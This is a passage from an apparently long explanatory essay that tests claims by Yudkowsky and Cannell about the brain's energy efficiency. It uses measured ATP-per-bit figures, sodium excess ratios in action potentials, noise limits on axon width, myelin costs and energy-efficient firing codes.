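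Some of the other 95% goes on housekeeping, but much of it supports computing, through signals that continue whatever a person is doing. *The restless brain* cites, with caution, estimates that 60–80% of the brain's energy goes on signalling linked to spikes. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University who was not involved in the review, told Quanta Magazine that he suspects most of the baseline energy goes on predicting what the body will need next. The small increase during a task is a net figure, because activity rises in the regions the task needs and falls in those that are busiest at rest.

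The brain's energy per computation is therefore hard to define. If we count only the extra watt used during a mental task, the brain seems about twenty times more efficient than if we count all 21 watts. The smaller figure leaves out the energy needed to keep the brain ready for the task, while the larger one includes energy spent on unrelated functions, such as regulating the heartbeat.

### Testing "half a million"

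In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson avoided part of this problem by measuring energy and information in the same cells of the blowfly retina. BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* describes how they recorded the voltage inside light-sensitive cells, calibrated the light by counting responses to single photons, and injected current to measure the membrane's resistance. Such measurements can be used to calculate the ion currents, and from those the rate at which the ion pumps use ATP. Dividing that rate by the rate at which a cell's signal carries information about the light gives the ATP used per bit.

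They estimated that it takes about 10^4 ATP molecules to send one bit across a synapse, and 10^6 to 10^7 to send one by spikes or by graded signals (voltages that vary smoothly) within cells. The 20 k_BT from one ATP is enough in principle to erase 29 bits at the Landauer limit. The synapse therefore uses about 290,000 times the Landauer limit per bit, and the other signals use 29 million to 290 million times the limit. The synapse figure is in some doubt, because Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), a group that included Laughlin, cite the same study for more than 100,000 ATP per bit, which would raise the ratio to nearly three million.

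Yudkowsky's figure of half a million corresponds to about 17,000 ATP per bit, which is near the bottom of the measured range. The passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that quotes him includes no calculation. He was broadly right to attribute the energy use to ion pumping, which accounts for most signalling energy, but in the revised budgets synapses use more energy than the spikes he had in mind.

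Lennie's figures allow another test, for humans. Dividing his 2.4 billion ATP per spike among 17,500 synapses gives about 137,000 ATP per synaptic operation, including its share of the axon's energy use. Correcting the squid factor would reduce this by about a quarter. To compare the result with the Landauer limit, we have to decide how many bits to count for one operation. The table makes the comparison for one bit, for the eight bits that an ordinary 8-bit operation discards, and for the 512 that a digital multiplier discards.

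| What counts as a bit | ATP per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bit sent across a blowfly synapse | 10^4 | 290,000 |
| A bit in the blowfly's spikes or graded signals | 10^6 to 10^7 | 29 million to 290 million |
| One human synaptic operation, worth 1 bit | 137,000 | 4 million |
| One human synaptic operation, worth 8 bits | 17,000 | 490,000 |
| One human synaptic operation, worth 512 bits | 270 | 7,700 |
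| A bit computed by a cortical neuron, from Levy and Calvert's 10^8 | 3.5 million | 100 million |

At eight bits, the result almost exactly matches Yudkowsky's. The match is a coincidence, because Lennie's data don't require assuming eight bits, and changing that assumption puts the same synapse anywhere from 7,700 to four million times the limit. Counting a share of the whole cortex's upkeep toward each operation would raise the figures further. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per synapse every second. At Lennie's firing rate, this is more than a million ATP for each spike that arrives.

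Even within a single cell, the energy used per bit varies. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* reports measurements in four species of fly whose light-sensitive cells use about 20% of their maximum energy in the dark. As the light grows brighter, the cells send more information, so this baseline energy use is spread over more bits and the energy per bit falls.

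The blowfly experiment also measured bits sent, while the Landauer limit applies to bits erased. A synapse may erase many bits to send one, and nobody has counted them. So the measurements support an estimate that sending a bit takes at least hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as the limit, but they don't establish a single figure for the efficiency of the brain's computation as a whole.

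These measurements also don't show whether a synapse could work with fewer ions. Each ATP provides about half an electronvolt, so the blowfly's 10^4 ATP per bit is about 5,300 electronvolts, close to Cannell's minimum of about 6,000 for one multiplication. Cannell could therefore accept the measurement and still deny that synapses waste energy.

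## Do action potentials waste energy?

Waste is easier to detect in a spike than in a synapse, because researchers can calculate the minimum sodium a spike needs and compare it with the amount that enters. In the squid's giant axon, about four times the minimum enters. In most of the mammalian neurons tested since 2009, the excess is much smaller.

### From sodium channel to pump

A spike charges the membrane and then discharges it. Once the voltage passes the threshold, sodium enters through pores called sodium channels. Its charge raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels, and the voltage peaks within a fraction of a millisecond. The sodium channels then inactivate, blocking themselves even though the voltage is still high. Potassium channels respond to the same rise in voltage but open later. Potassium flows out through them and brings the voltage back near its resting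 level, and the pumps then move the ions back.

As in the energy budgets, the minimum charge needed for an action potential is the capacitance times the change in voltage. Models of neurons usually assume a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, as *Ectopic burst induced by blockade of axonal potassium channels* does for axons in the mouse hippocampus. If the voltage rises by 100 millivolts, the charge is 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 coulombs per square centimetre, or 10^-15 coulombs per square micrometre. One sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, so about 6,200 ions have to enter through each square micrometre of membrane. The cell uses one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so removing them all takes about 2,100 ATP molecules.

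The excess ratio is the sodium charge that actually enters divided by this minimum. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, write it as ∫I_Na dt / (C_m ΔV), where I_Na is the sodium current, C_m the capacitance and ΔV the change in voltage. The ratio rises above 1 mainly because the sodium and potassium currents overlap. If potassium channels open while sodium is still flowing in, each potassium ion that leaves cancels the charge of a sodium ion that enters. This exchange doesn't change the voltage, but the pumps have to move both ions back.

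*Dendritic Properties Control Energy Efficiency of Action Potentials in Cortical Pyramidal Cells* describes a source of excess besides potassium. In the paper's computer model, current drains from the cell body into the dendrites while the spike rises, so extra sodium has to enter to make up for it. The excess ratio includes this loss, but a measure of potassium overlap during the falling phase doesn't.

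### A figure from squid

In the early 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the mechanism of the spike in the squid's giant axon, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They described the behaviour of its channels in equations that neuroscientists still use. In the 1970s, Hodgkin calculated from simulations of this axon at 18 °C that about four times the minimum amount of sodium enters during a spike.

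The ratio depends strongly on temperature. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, reran the squid equations and got a ratio of 3.85 at 18 °C, close to Hodgkin's figure, but 11.2 at 6.3 °C. The colder spike is slightly taller, which raises the minimum a little, but the sodium entry more than triples. However, *Metabolic efficiency with fast spiking in the squid axon* reports nearly the same sodium entry at both temperatures. Modified equations, with slightly faster channels and a longer delay before potassium flows, lower the ratio to about 2.5. The factor of four therefore depends on the axon, the temperature and the equations used.

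Attwell and Laughlin used it as a reasonable stopgap in their 2001 budget because, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, nobody had yet measured the currents in the axon branches of pyramidal cells, the cortex's main type of neuron.

### Measurements in mammals

Henrik Alle doubted the factor of four, so he and his colleagues tested it in the mossy fibres of the rat hippocampus, which are thin axons without the fatty insulation that covers many long-distance fibres. They recorded the voltage of a spike as it travelled down the axon and measured the currents behind it. *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (Alle, Roth and Geiger, 2009) reported that only 1.3 times the minimum sodium enters. The sodium current dies away quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two hardly overlap. *Action potential reconstitution from measured current waveforms* (Roth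 and Alle, 2009) presented a computer model that rebuilds the spike's voltage from the measured sodium, potassium and calcium currents.

In *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, Carter and Bean (2009) studied several types of mouse neuron at 37 °C. In cortical pyramidal cells, nearly all the sodium entered while the spike was rising, and the total was about 25% above the minimum. Fast-spiking cells, which can fire at very high rates, took in about twice the minimum because their sodium channels did not inactivate completely, so sodium continued to enter while potassium was leaving.

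The ratio also varies within a single cell. In *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost*, Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues (2012) studied pyramidal cells in the rat cortex. They found that a spike is inefficient where it begins, at the start of the axon, and as it travels into the axon, but efficient as it travels back into the dendrites. The inefficiency varied with the cell's resting voltage. In their simulations, the start of the axon and the gaps in its insulation used the most energy per area of membrane, but they are small, so the dendrites and the axon's side branches accounted for most of the cell's total.

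In *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018) argued that earlier researchers had measured the wrong part of fast-spiking cells, because they recorded from the cell body while more than 95% of these cells' sodium channels are in the axon. Working at 34–37 °C, they recorded a spike in the axon, pulled off a small patch of membrane with a glass pipette, replayed the spike's voltage across the patch and measured the currents. The median ratio in 34 recordings was 1.6. A second method, which fitted a model axon to the measured currents, gave 1.46. The ratio was lower in older animals, falling from 2.3 in one axon from an 18-day-old to 1.3 in one from a 38-day-old.

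In pyramidal cells, by contrast, the ratio seems to be higher in the axon than in the cell body. Hu and colleagues give an axonal ratio of 1.8 to 2.3, from the 2012 experiments on rats, well above the 1.25 from mice. Howarth and colleagues used 1.24 for the whole neuron in their energy budget. If 2 were typical, spikes would account for a little under a quarter of the total in that budget instead of 16%. Synapses would still use more, at about 40%.

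All these ratios come from rodents, and human neurons may differ. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* reports that sodium channels in human pyramidal cells inactivate more slowly and less completely than in mice, while the potassium channels open faster. Both differences should increase the overlap if nothing else changes. But the human channels also respond at different voltages, so we can't infer a ratio from their speeds alone.

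### Seven neurons compared

Sengupta and colleagues wanted to know whether the squid or the mammals were unusual. They took published models of seven neurons, ran each until it fired regularly, and added up the sodium that entered during one spike. For six of the models, they then used a computer to search for channel properties that would reduce the sodium entry. They varied the number of sodium and potassium channels and how fast the channels opened or inactivated, but kept the spike at its original height. The table gives the results in nanocoulombs of charge per square centimetre, with ratios calculated from them.

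| Neuron | Sodium entry | Minimum | Excess ratio | Ratio after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon (6.3 °C) | 1,098 | 98 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Crab leg motor axon | 364 | 106 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 186 | 61 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mouse fast-spiking cortical cell | 315 | 129 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 76 | 56 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Rat cerebellar granule cell | 72 | 69 | 1.0 | not tried |
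| Mouse thalamic relay cell | 65 | 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The squid is an outlier even among the invertebrates, and the three most efficient neurons are all mammalian. These three also produce the smallest spikes apart from the honeybee's, so the minimum sodium entry they need is low. The overlap between sodium and potassium currents accounts for nearly all the differences in sodium entry.

A spike's energy use is hard to predict from its shape. In one study, adjusting the channels produced two spikes of similar height and width, one with a sodium influx of 2,244 nanocoulombs and the other with 1,275. The voltage depends only on the difference between the inward and outward currents, so two large currents that mostly cancel can produce the same spike as two small ones.

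Some sodium can be wasted even at a ratio of 1.0. In the thalamic cell, 15 of the 65 nanocoulombs of sodium charge overlapped with the potassium current, and the remaining 50 were not enough to charge the membrane on their own. Other currents must have supplied the rest, presumably including the steady current that the researchers injected to make the model fire. In a living brain, synapses supply that current, and the pumps must also remove the sodium that enters through them.

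### Fast channels and warm brains

Across these studies, an efficient spike requires sodium channels to inactivate quickly and potassium channels to open only after they have done so. In the fast-spiking axons that Hu and colleagues recorded, the sodium conductance (how easily sodium passes through the membrane) faded with a time constant of 89 microseconds, and the potassium current began 123 microseconds after the sodium current. The researchers also tested whether the sodium channels were closing only because the voltage had fallen. When they stretched out the falling phase of the spike to keep the voltage high for longer, hardly any more sodium entered, because the channels had already inactivated.

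*Fast sodium channel gating supports localized and efficient axonal action potential initiation* reaches a similar conclusion about mossy fibres. In its model, fast inactivation helps charge the membrane with little wasted current.

Warmth speeds up all of these channels. Yu and colleagues argued that body temperature explains most of the difference between squid and mammals. They assumed that channels work 2.3 times faster for each rise of 10 °C, which makes them nearly five times faster at 37 °C than at 18 °C. Their model of a cortical axon had a ratio of about 4 at 18 °C, as in the squid, but only 1.41 at 37 °C. The squid model stopped firing above about 28 °C, where its ratio was 2.5. Extrapolating its curve to 37 °C gave 1.89.

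Spikes also get shorter as the temperature rises, but in Yu and colleagues' model the energy saving depended more on the speed of the channels than on the length of the spike. When they made the voltage follow a fixed course and changed only the channel speeds, a short spike with slow channels still had a large overlap, while a long spike with fast channels had little. They then warmed the model while holding one channel speed constant at a time. Warming made the spikes less efficient when they held sodium inactivation constant, but most of the improvement remained when they held either of the other two speeds constant.

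The same group warmed pyramidal cells in brain slices, and the spikes became shorter and smaller, as the model predicted. This supports the model but does not confirm its ratios, since the researchers did not measure how much sodium entered the real cells. The cells also fired more often when warm, particularly above about 35 °C. In the model, the higher firing rate eventually outweighed the drop in sodium entry per spike, so total sodium entry for a constant input was lowest between 37 and 42 °C.

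Temperature probably isn't the whole explanation. The mammalian models in the table use data gathered at room temperature, and three of the four are still efficient. In Yu's own extrapolation, a warm squid axon is also still somewhat less efficient than a cortical one. Warmth and different channels both seem to make mammalian neurons more efficient, but these studies don't show how much each contributes.

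*Exploring Energy-Efficiency of Axonal Spikes Using Models of Hippocampal Mossy Fiber* (Kamiya, 2026) simulated an axon firing repeatedly and found that the overlap shrinks from one spike to the next. Potassium channels gradually inactivate during the train of spikes, which delays the potassium current further. The effect disappeared when the model used potassium channels that don't inactivate. This is a conference abstract about simulations, but Hu and colleagues had also measured a slight fall in the ratio during repeated firing in a different type of axon. Ratios from single spikes may therefore overstate the waste in an axon that fires repeatedly.

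### What the extra sodium buys

Some of the excess is useful. A neuron can't fire again until enough of its sodium channels have recovered from inactivation. It can fire quickly by ending each spike with a strong potassium current before the sodium channels have fully inactivated. This leaves more channels ready for the next spike, but it makes the sodium and potassium currents overlap. Carter and Bean explained the higher sodium entry in fast-spiking cells this way.

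Hu and colleagues showed that a short spike does not have to waste energy. They varied the speed of sodium inactivation and the strength of the potassium current in a model. Spike duration ranged from 0.14 to 0.44 milliseconds and the excess ratio from 1.2 to 4.8, and duration and excess ratio were nearly independent. The spike could be short with either slow inactivation and a strong potassium current or fast inactivation and a weak one, but the first combination used more energy. The real axons had the second combination. Their sodium channels also recover quickly from inactivation, so the cells can still fire at high rates.

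Other neurons seem to use the extra sodium for speed or reliability. In the squid, overlap comes partly from a high density of channels, which makes the spike travel faster. The giant axon triggers the animal's escape, so a delay could be fatal, and it fires rarely enough that the energy hardly matters. Sengupta and colleagues cite modelling in which the squid's combination of channel density and axon width uses close to the least energy possible for the speed it achieves. Hallermann and colleagues concluded that the high energy use at the start of a pyramidal cell's axon is a trade-off, because it helps the axon conduct rapid trains of spikes without dropping any.

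We should therefore be careful about calling the other neurons in the table wasteful. The computer search shows that a crab's axon could produce a spike of the same height with less than half the sodium, but it did not require the new spike to travel as fast, repeat as often or arrive as reliably. It also did not check that a protein could have all the properties it chose, although the channel speeds were within the range recorded in experiments. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* (2010) proposes that neurons use as little energy as they can while still doing what they have to do. This is harder to test than whether the ratio is close to 1.

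### Revising the budgets

Sengupta and colleagues redid Attwell and Laughlin's calculation with the corrected ratio of 1.2 instead of 4. They estimated that the average neuron in the rat cortex could fire 6.8 times a second on the same energy supply, instead of 4.

The correction also raises Lennie's low estimate of firing rates in the human cortex, but only from 0.16 to about 0.23 spikes a second, so it undermines his estimate less than Yu and colleagues suggested.

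The difference is larger for fast-spiking cells. Hu and colleagues estimated that one spike in such a cell uses 107 million ATP molecules, compared with at least 400 million in a large pyramidal cell. Cells of this type make up 2.6% of neurons in the hippocampus and 4.6% in the neocortex, but they fire about twenty times as often as the main neurons. By these figures, they use 12–21% of the energy spent on spikes. (The paper gives 14–25%, apparently because it leaves the fast-spiking cells' own use out of the total.) If their ratio were 4, as in the squid, they would use 26–39%.

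### An efficient spike is still far from the Landauer limit

Even at an excess ratio of 1, when only the sodium needed to charge the membrane enters, an action potential uses far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. At 20 k_BT per ATP, the 2,100 ATP in the worked example come to about 40,000 k_BT per square micrometre of membrane, or about 60,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. The total for a spike is higher because the spike has to charge the membrane along the whole length of the axon.

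Sengupta and colleagues describe a typical pyramidal cell in the rat cortex, which uses about 4 centimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres wide, to reach 10,000 synapses. That axon has about 38,000 square micrometres of membrane. Charging the membrane once takes at least 236 million sodium ions, and pumping them out takes about 80 million ATP, or 1.6 billion k_BT. Shared among the synapses, this is 160,000 k_BT each. If we count one bit delivered to each synapse, even a spike with no excess sodium uses about 230,000 times the Landauer limit per bit, excluding any energy the synapse uses to process it.

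Lowering the ratio from 4 to 1.3 cut the estimate by a factor of three. That matters for calculating how often neurons can fire, but it is small next to Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. He attributed the inefficiency to the thousands of ions that have to cross each stretch of axon, and thousands do cross even in an efficient mammalian spike. At 6,200 ions per square micrometre, an axon 0.3 micrometres wide needs nearly 6,000 ions for every micrometre of length.

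Moving one sodium ion through 100 millivolts takes only a tenth of an electronvolt, or 3.7 k_BT. The total is large because thousands of ions per square micrometre of membrane all signal the same spike. Cannell could reply that a reliable signal needs that many. The excess ratio can't settle whether it does, because its minimum is calculated for a given membrane area and spike height.

Sengupta and colleagues came across the second of these assumptions while searching for spikes that use less energy. When they allowed the squid's spike to be lower than its natural 98 millivolts, the search always ended at the lowest height allowed, down to 40 millivolts in one run, and energy use fell with it. They had to set a minimum height because the search would otherwise have eliminated the spike.

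## Does noise stop axons from being thinner and cheaper?

A neuron could use less energy per spike if its axons were thinner. A spike has to charge the axon's whole membrane, and the membrane area per millimetre is proportional to the diameter, so an axon half as wide needs half as much sodium. The side branches that connect pyramidal cells to their neighbours average about 0.3 micrometres across. One millimetre of an axon this wide has π × 0.3 × 1,000, or about 940, square micrometres of membrane. At 2,100 ATP per square micrometre, a spike uses about 2 million ATP per millimetre, which is about 170 femtojoules (1.7 × 10^-13 joules) at 8.6 × 10^-20 joules per ATP. An excess ratio of 1.3 would raise this to 220 femtojoules.

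At a width of 0.1 micrometres, the minimum would fall to 57 femtojoules. The spike would also travel about 58% as fast, since speed grows roughly with the square root of the width. Simulations suggest that axons much thinner than this would start to fire by themselves, which would limit their width more firmly than the loss of speed does.

### How one channel can start a spike

Heat makes sodium channels open at random, even without a spike. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that this does little harm in an ordinary axon because the channel closes before many ions get in. In a very thin axon, the same few ions have less membrane to charge. The narrow core also resists current along the axon, so the charge stays near the open channel.

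Cable theory, the standard mathematics of current leaking out of a long thin conductor, can be used to estimate how much more one open sodium channel raises the voltage in a thinner axon. A typical sodium channel has a conductance of about 20 picosiemens, according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007). With the electrical resistances from one of that paper's models, a channel that stayed open would raise the voltage by about 1 millivolt in an axon 1 micrometre across, 5 millivolts at 0.3 micrometres and 23 millivolts at 0.1. Neurons typically fire when the voltage is 10 to 20 millivolts above rest, so one channel can set off a false spike in the thinnest of these axons if it stays open for unusually long.

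### Simulating axons too thin to record from

Recording from such thin axons is difficult, so *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) simulated them, with each channel opening and closing at random. The simulated axons were a millimetre long and between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide, with 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels per square micrometre. Below 0.1 micrometres, a single channel could drive the axon to threshold, and the axon fired more than five false spikes a second. Doubling or halving the channel densities did not change this.

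Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005) compared squid axons with those of the rodent cortex in *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*. Rockefeller University Press' *Axon size matters* reports that the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as an axon gets thinner. These spikes begin to appear at a critical diameter of 0.15 micrometres for a pyramidal cell's axon and 0.2 micrometres for a squid's, according to the passage quoted in BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*.

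False spikes are still rare at the critical diameter, which BioNumbers defines by a rate of more than 0.02 false spikes a second. If human cortical neurons fire about 0.23 times a second, as Lennie's corrected figures imply, that would be roughly one false spike for every ten real ones. False spikes become frequent enough to disrupt communication only below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, the range usually given as the limit.

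Electron microscopy shows that real axons have about the same minimum width, with the thinnest known fibres measuring 0.1 micrometres across. C-fibres, which carry pain signals, measure 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, and the parallel fibres of the cerebellum average 0.2.

This agreement is good evidence that noise is the reason axons aren't thinner, because the simulations started from the properties of channels and membranes. It isn't proof, since something else could stop axons at a similar width. One candidate is the space needed for mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that very small compartments of a neuron can't hold enough mitochondria to power their spikes. Axons need ATP too, but the calculation is for compartments several micrometres across, so it doesn't give a minimum width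 for axons.

### What the limit depends on

The minimum width depends, though not very strongly, on the conductance of one channel, the resistance of the membrane and the temperature. By the cable formula, the width at which one open channel can bring an axon to threshold is proportional to the channel's conductance to the power of two thirds, and to the cube root of the membrane's resistance. Halving the conductance would therefore reduce the minimum width by 37%, and halving the resistance would reduce it by 21%. Known channels in axons have conductances of 10 to 50 picosiemens. Even if every channel had the lowest conductance in that range, the minimum width would fall only from 0.1 to about 0.06 micrometres.

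In simulations published in 2007, Faisal and Laughlin raised and lowered these properties and the channel densities by 50%. In every case the axon showed the same kinds of noise, became too noisy to use, or failed to produce spikes. Cooling should make the noise worse, because a channel that opens by chance stays open longer and lets in more charge. Body heat therefore seems to make thin axons more reliable, as well as making their spikes more efficient.

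Noise also affects axons that are wide enough to work. White, Rubinstein and Kay show in *Channel noise in neurons* that the relative noise in a current is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of channels. The number of channels that contribute to a spike's rise is proportional to the axon's diameter to the power of 1.5. Halving the diameter therefore leaves about 35% of these channels and raises the relative noise by about 68%.

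In the 2007 simulations, fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, even in the thinnest axons. Noise mostly affected their timing. In a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the typical variation in a spike's timing grew from 0.38 to 0.6 milliseconds over 2 millimetres, and the information carried fell from 3.5 to 2.6 bits per spike. Faisal and Laughlin concluded that axons wider than 0.5 micrometres are reliable.

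Charging 2 millimetres of the same axon takes at least 2.6 million ATP, so each of the 2.6 bits that arrive uses about a million ATP. This is at the bottom of the range that Laughlin and his colleagues measured for signals within cells of the blowfly retina, although a longer axon would use more.

### Could better channels help?

Channels that sense voltage more precisely might make axons less noisy. In *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculated how precise they could be. A channel detects voltage through the charge of nearby ions, and heat constantly moves those ions in and out of its range. Over 10 microseconds, this limits a channel-sized sensor to an accuracy of about 10 millivolts. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the measuring time, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as long.

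By this calculation, a channel could detect a 10-millivolt change in 0.1 to 10 microseconds, depending on the size of its sensing part. In experiments, single channels respond in about 100 microseconds, which is 10 to 1,000 times slower. Betancourt and Machta say real channels come within an order of magnitude of the bound, partly because some fast axons need a response in about 10 microseconds. They can't rule out that a different kind of measurement would be less sensitive to the noise.

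This supports Laughlin's remark about cortical axons, but not the claim that they are close to the Landauer limit. Even in the thinnest workable axon, a spike uses 57 femtojoules per millimetre, about 19 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Quieter channels would not bring energy use close to that limit. A membrane is about 5 nanometres thick, so an axon 0.02 micrometres across would have a core only half as wide as the whole axon. Even if such an axon worked, a spike would still use nearly four million times the limit per millimetre.

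### Myelin saves charge but needs upkeep

Vertebrates can also reduce the charge a spike needs without thinning the axon. Cells called oligodendrocytes wrap many of the brain's longer axons in myelin, a stack of fatty membranes. They leave small gaps called nodes of Ranvier, where the sodium channels cluster. The layers act as capacitors in series, so changing the voltage across the whole stack takes much less charge than changing it across one membrane.

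Harris and Attwell (2012), in *The Energetics of CNS White Matter*, calculated the effect for the rat optic nerve, where the average myelinated axon is 0.77 micrometres wide and has six wraps of myelin. The myelin reduces the capacitance of each millimetre of axon to about a twelfth. The table gives the resulting energy per spike if no excess sodium enters.

| Axon | Femtojoules per millimetre | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
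|---|---|---|
| Bare, 0.1 micrometres | 57 | 19 million |
| Bare, 0.3 micrometres | 170 | 57 million |
| Bare, 0.77 micrometres | 430 | 145 million |
| Myelinated, 0.77 micrometres | 38 | 13 million |

The myelinated axon uses less energy per spike than the thinnest unmyelinated axon that noise allows, even though it is nearly eight times as wide. The noise limit on width therefore does not set a minimum energy per spike, even for axons made of membrane and protein.

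But myelin takes energy to build and maintain. Harris and Attwell estimated that making one gram of it uses 3.3 × 10^23 ATP. An axon 1 micrometre wide would have to carry about 19 million spikes to save the energy used to make its own myelin. At the optic nerve's average of 4.3 spikes a second, that would take 51 days.

Maintaining myelin uses more energy in the long run than building it, because an oligodendrocyte must keep pumping ions to hold its resting voltage. Harris and Attwell calculated that myelin saves energy overall only if the axon fires more than 12.4 times a second. At 4.3 spikes a second, maintenance uses nearly three times as much energy as the myelin saves. Only the largest fibres fired fast enough for myelin to save energy overall. The threshold is uncertain, but other measurements of oligodendrocytes would raise it to 52 or 71 spikes a second, so myelin's clearer advantage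 is that signals travel faster.

White matter, which contains most of the myelin, uses only a third as much energy as grey matter, according to *Axons*, a commentary in the journal eLife. Harris and Attwell found that this is mainly because white matter lacks synapses. *Saltatory conduction in unmyelinated axons* points out that all the axons near the 0.1-micrometre limit lack myelin. This may be because myelin takes up space.

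### Saving energy by staying silent

Neurons can also save energy by firing less often. Suppose that we divide time into slots just long enough for one spike, and that a neuron fires in a fraction p of them. If the slots are independent and there is no noise, each slot carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is highest, at one bit, when the neuron fires in half the slots. But if a spike uses r times as much energy as a silent slot, the number of bits per unit of energy is

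H(p) / (1 − p + rp).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best firing rate p, which satisfies p = (1 − p)^r. Levy and Baxter (1996) showed in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the best rate falls as spikes use more energy. *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* gives a general rule for noiseless codes, in which the best frequency of each symbol falls exponentially with the energy it uses.

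If r is 100, a neuron sends the most bits per joule when p is about 0.033. A cortical neuron can fire at most about 400 times a second, so its most efficient rate would be about 13 spikes a second. It would send the most information by firing in half the slots, or 200 times a second. At 13 spikes a second, it would send about a fifth as much for a twelfth of the energy, which is two and a half times as many bits per joule. Levy and Baxter put the actual average in the neocortex at 10 to 20 spikes a second, far below 200.

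That apparently good match used r = 100, which was only an example. The energy budgets for rats allow a better estimate. Adding Howarth and colleagues' figure for the spike to Attwell and Laughlin's for synapses gives about 390 million ATP molecules per spike. Pumping ions at rest uses about 0.85 million in a 2.5-millisecond slot. This makes r about 460 and the best rate 4 spikes a second, the same rate used in both budgets. If we add housekeeping to the energy of a silent slot, r falls to about 110 and the best rate rises to 12.

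The formula fits humans less well. With housekeeping energy included, Lennie's figures give a most efficient rate of nearly 5 spikes a second, about thirty times the rate he thinks the cortex's energy supply can sustain. That limited supply could explain the difference, because a neuron that can't get enough energy to fire at its most efficient rate has to fire more slowly. Attwell and Laughlin also predicted sparse firing from the energy supply, with at most 15% of neurons active at once.

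Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubted whether codes that are optimal without noise explain how real neurons fire, and *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* found that noise strongly changes the optimal code. The theory gives a plausible reason why neurons are silent most of the time, but it doesn't predict their firing rates precisely. It also takes the energy of a spike as given, so a neuron could follow the optimal code and still use far more energy per spike than another kind of device would need.

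## Does a synapse need so many ions to do its work?

Yudkowsky's 2023 objection started from the roughly 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions used for each spike that crosses a synapse. He could not see why sending one spike should take so many.

Cannell's answer depends on what a synapse does with a spike. He compares a synapse to a weight in an artificial neural network, a number that multiplies a signal passing between units and changes as the network learns. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he added that some synapses must also decode a value from the timing of several spikes. He wrote that anyone who thinks a synapse merely combines two bits will of course conclude that it uses many orders of magnitude too much energy.

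### From noise to a number of ions

A synapse is an analog device, which means that it represents a quantity by how much charge flows. Suppose that N ions cross a membrane on average, each independently and at random. The number that actually cross will vary by about √N. Amounts that differ by less than √N are hard to tell apart, so the device has roughly N/√N = √N distinguishable levels. A precision of b bits requires 2^b levels, which gives

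N = 2^(2b).

Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many ions. Eight bits take 65,536 ions, and going from seven bits to eight accounts for three quarters of them.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reaches the same relation by subtracting the entropy of the noise from log₂ N. He assumes that each charge carrier goes the wrong way with a probability p of at least 0.06, given the roughly 70 millivolts at which neurons operate. The entropy of the noise is then about ½ log₂(2πe p(1 − p)N). At p = 0.06, the factor 2πe p(1 − p) is 0.96, close enough to 1 to ignore, so ½ log₂ N bits remain. Cannell rounds the number of carriers needed for eight bits up to 100,000 and assumes 0.1 electronvolts of energy for each. At 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, the whole brain would need a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

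A real synapse stores neurotransmitter molecules in small sacs called vesicles and releases a whole vesicle at a time. BioNumbers' *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* quotes an estimate by Attwell and Laughlin of 164,000 ATP per vesicle. This includes the energy spent on the calcium that triggers the release, the ions that enter the receiving cell, and the recycling of the vesicle and its contents. At about half an electronvolt per ATP, the total is 88,000 electronvolts. The table compares this with the minimum at several levels of precision.

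| Precision | Carriers needed | Minimum energy (electronvolts) | Brain's minimum at 10^14 operations a second | Energy per vesicle as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 bits | 111 | 11 | 0.2 milliwatts | 7,900 |
| 4 bits | 256 | 26 | 0.4 milliwatts | 3,400 |
| 4.7 bits | 680 | 68 | 1.1 milliwatts | 1,300 |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 102 | 1.6 milliwatts | 860 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,550 | 105 milliwatts | 13 |

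If a synapse multiplies with eight-bit precision, it is about one order of magnitude above Cannell's minimum, as he claims. With five-bit precision, the gap is nearly three orders of magnitude.

Cannell points out that his 100,000 carriers match estimates of how many ions enter the receiving cell at a typical synapse. The match is only weak support for eight bits, because a synapse would need many ions even to send a plain yes or no. It has to move enough charge to change the voltage of a cell far larger than itself, and Cannell himself describes it as an amplifier.

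### Five bits or eight?

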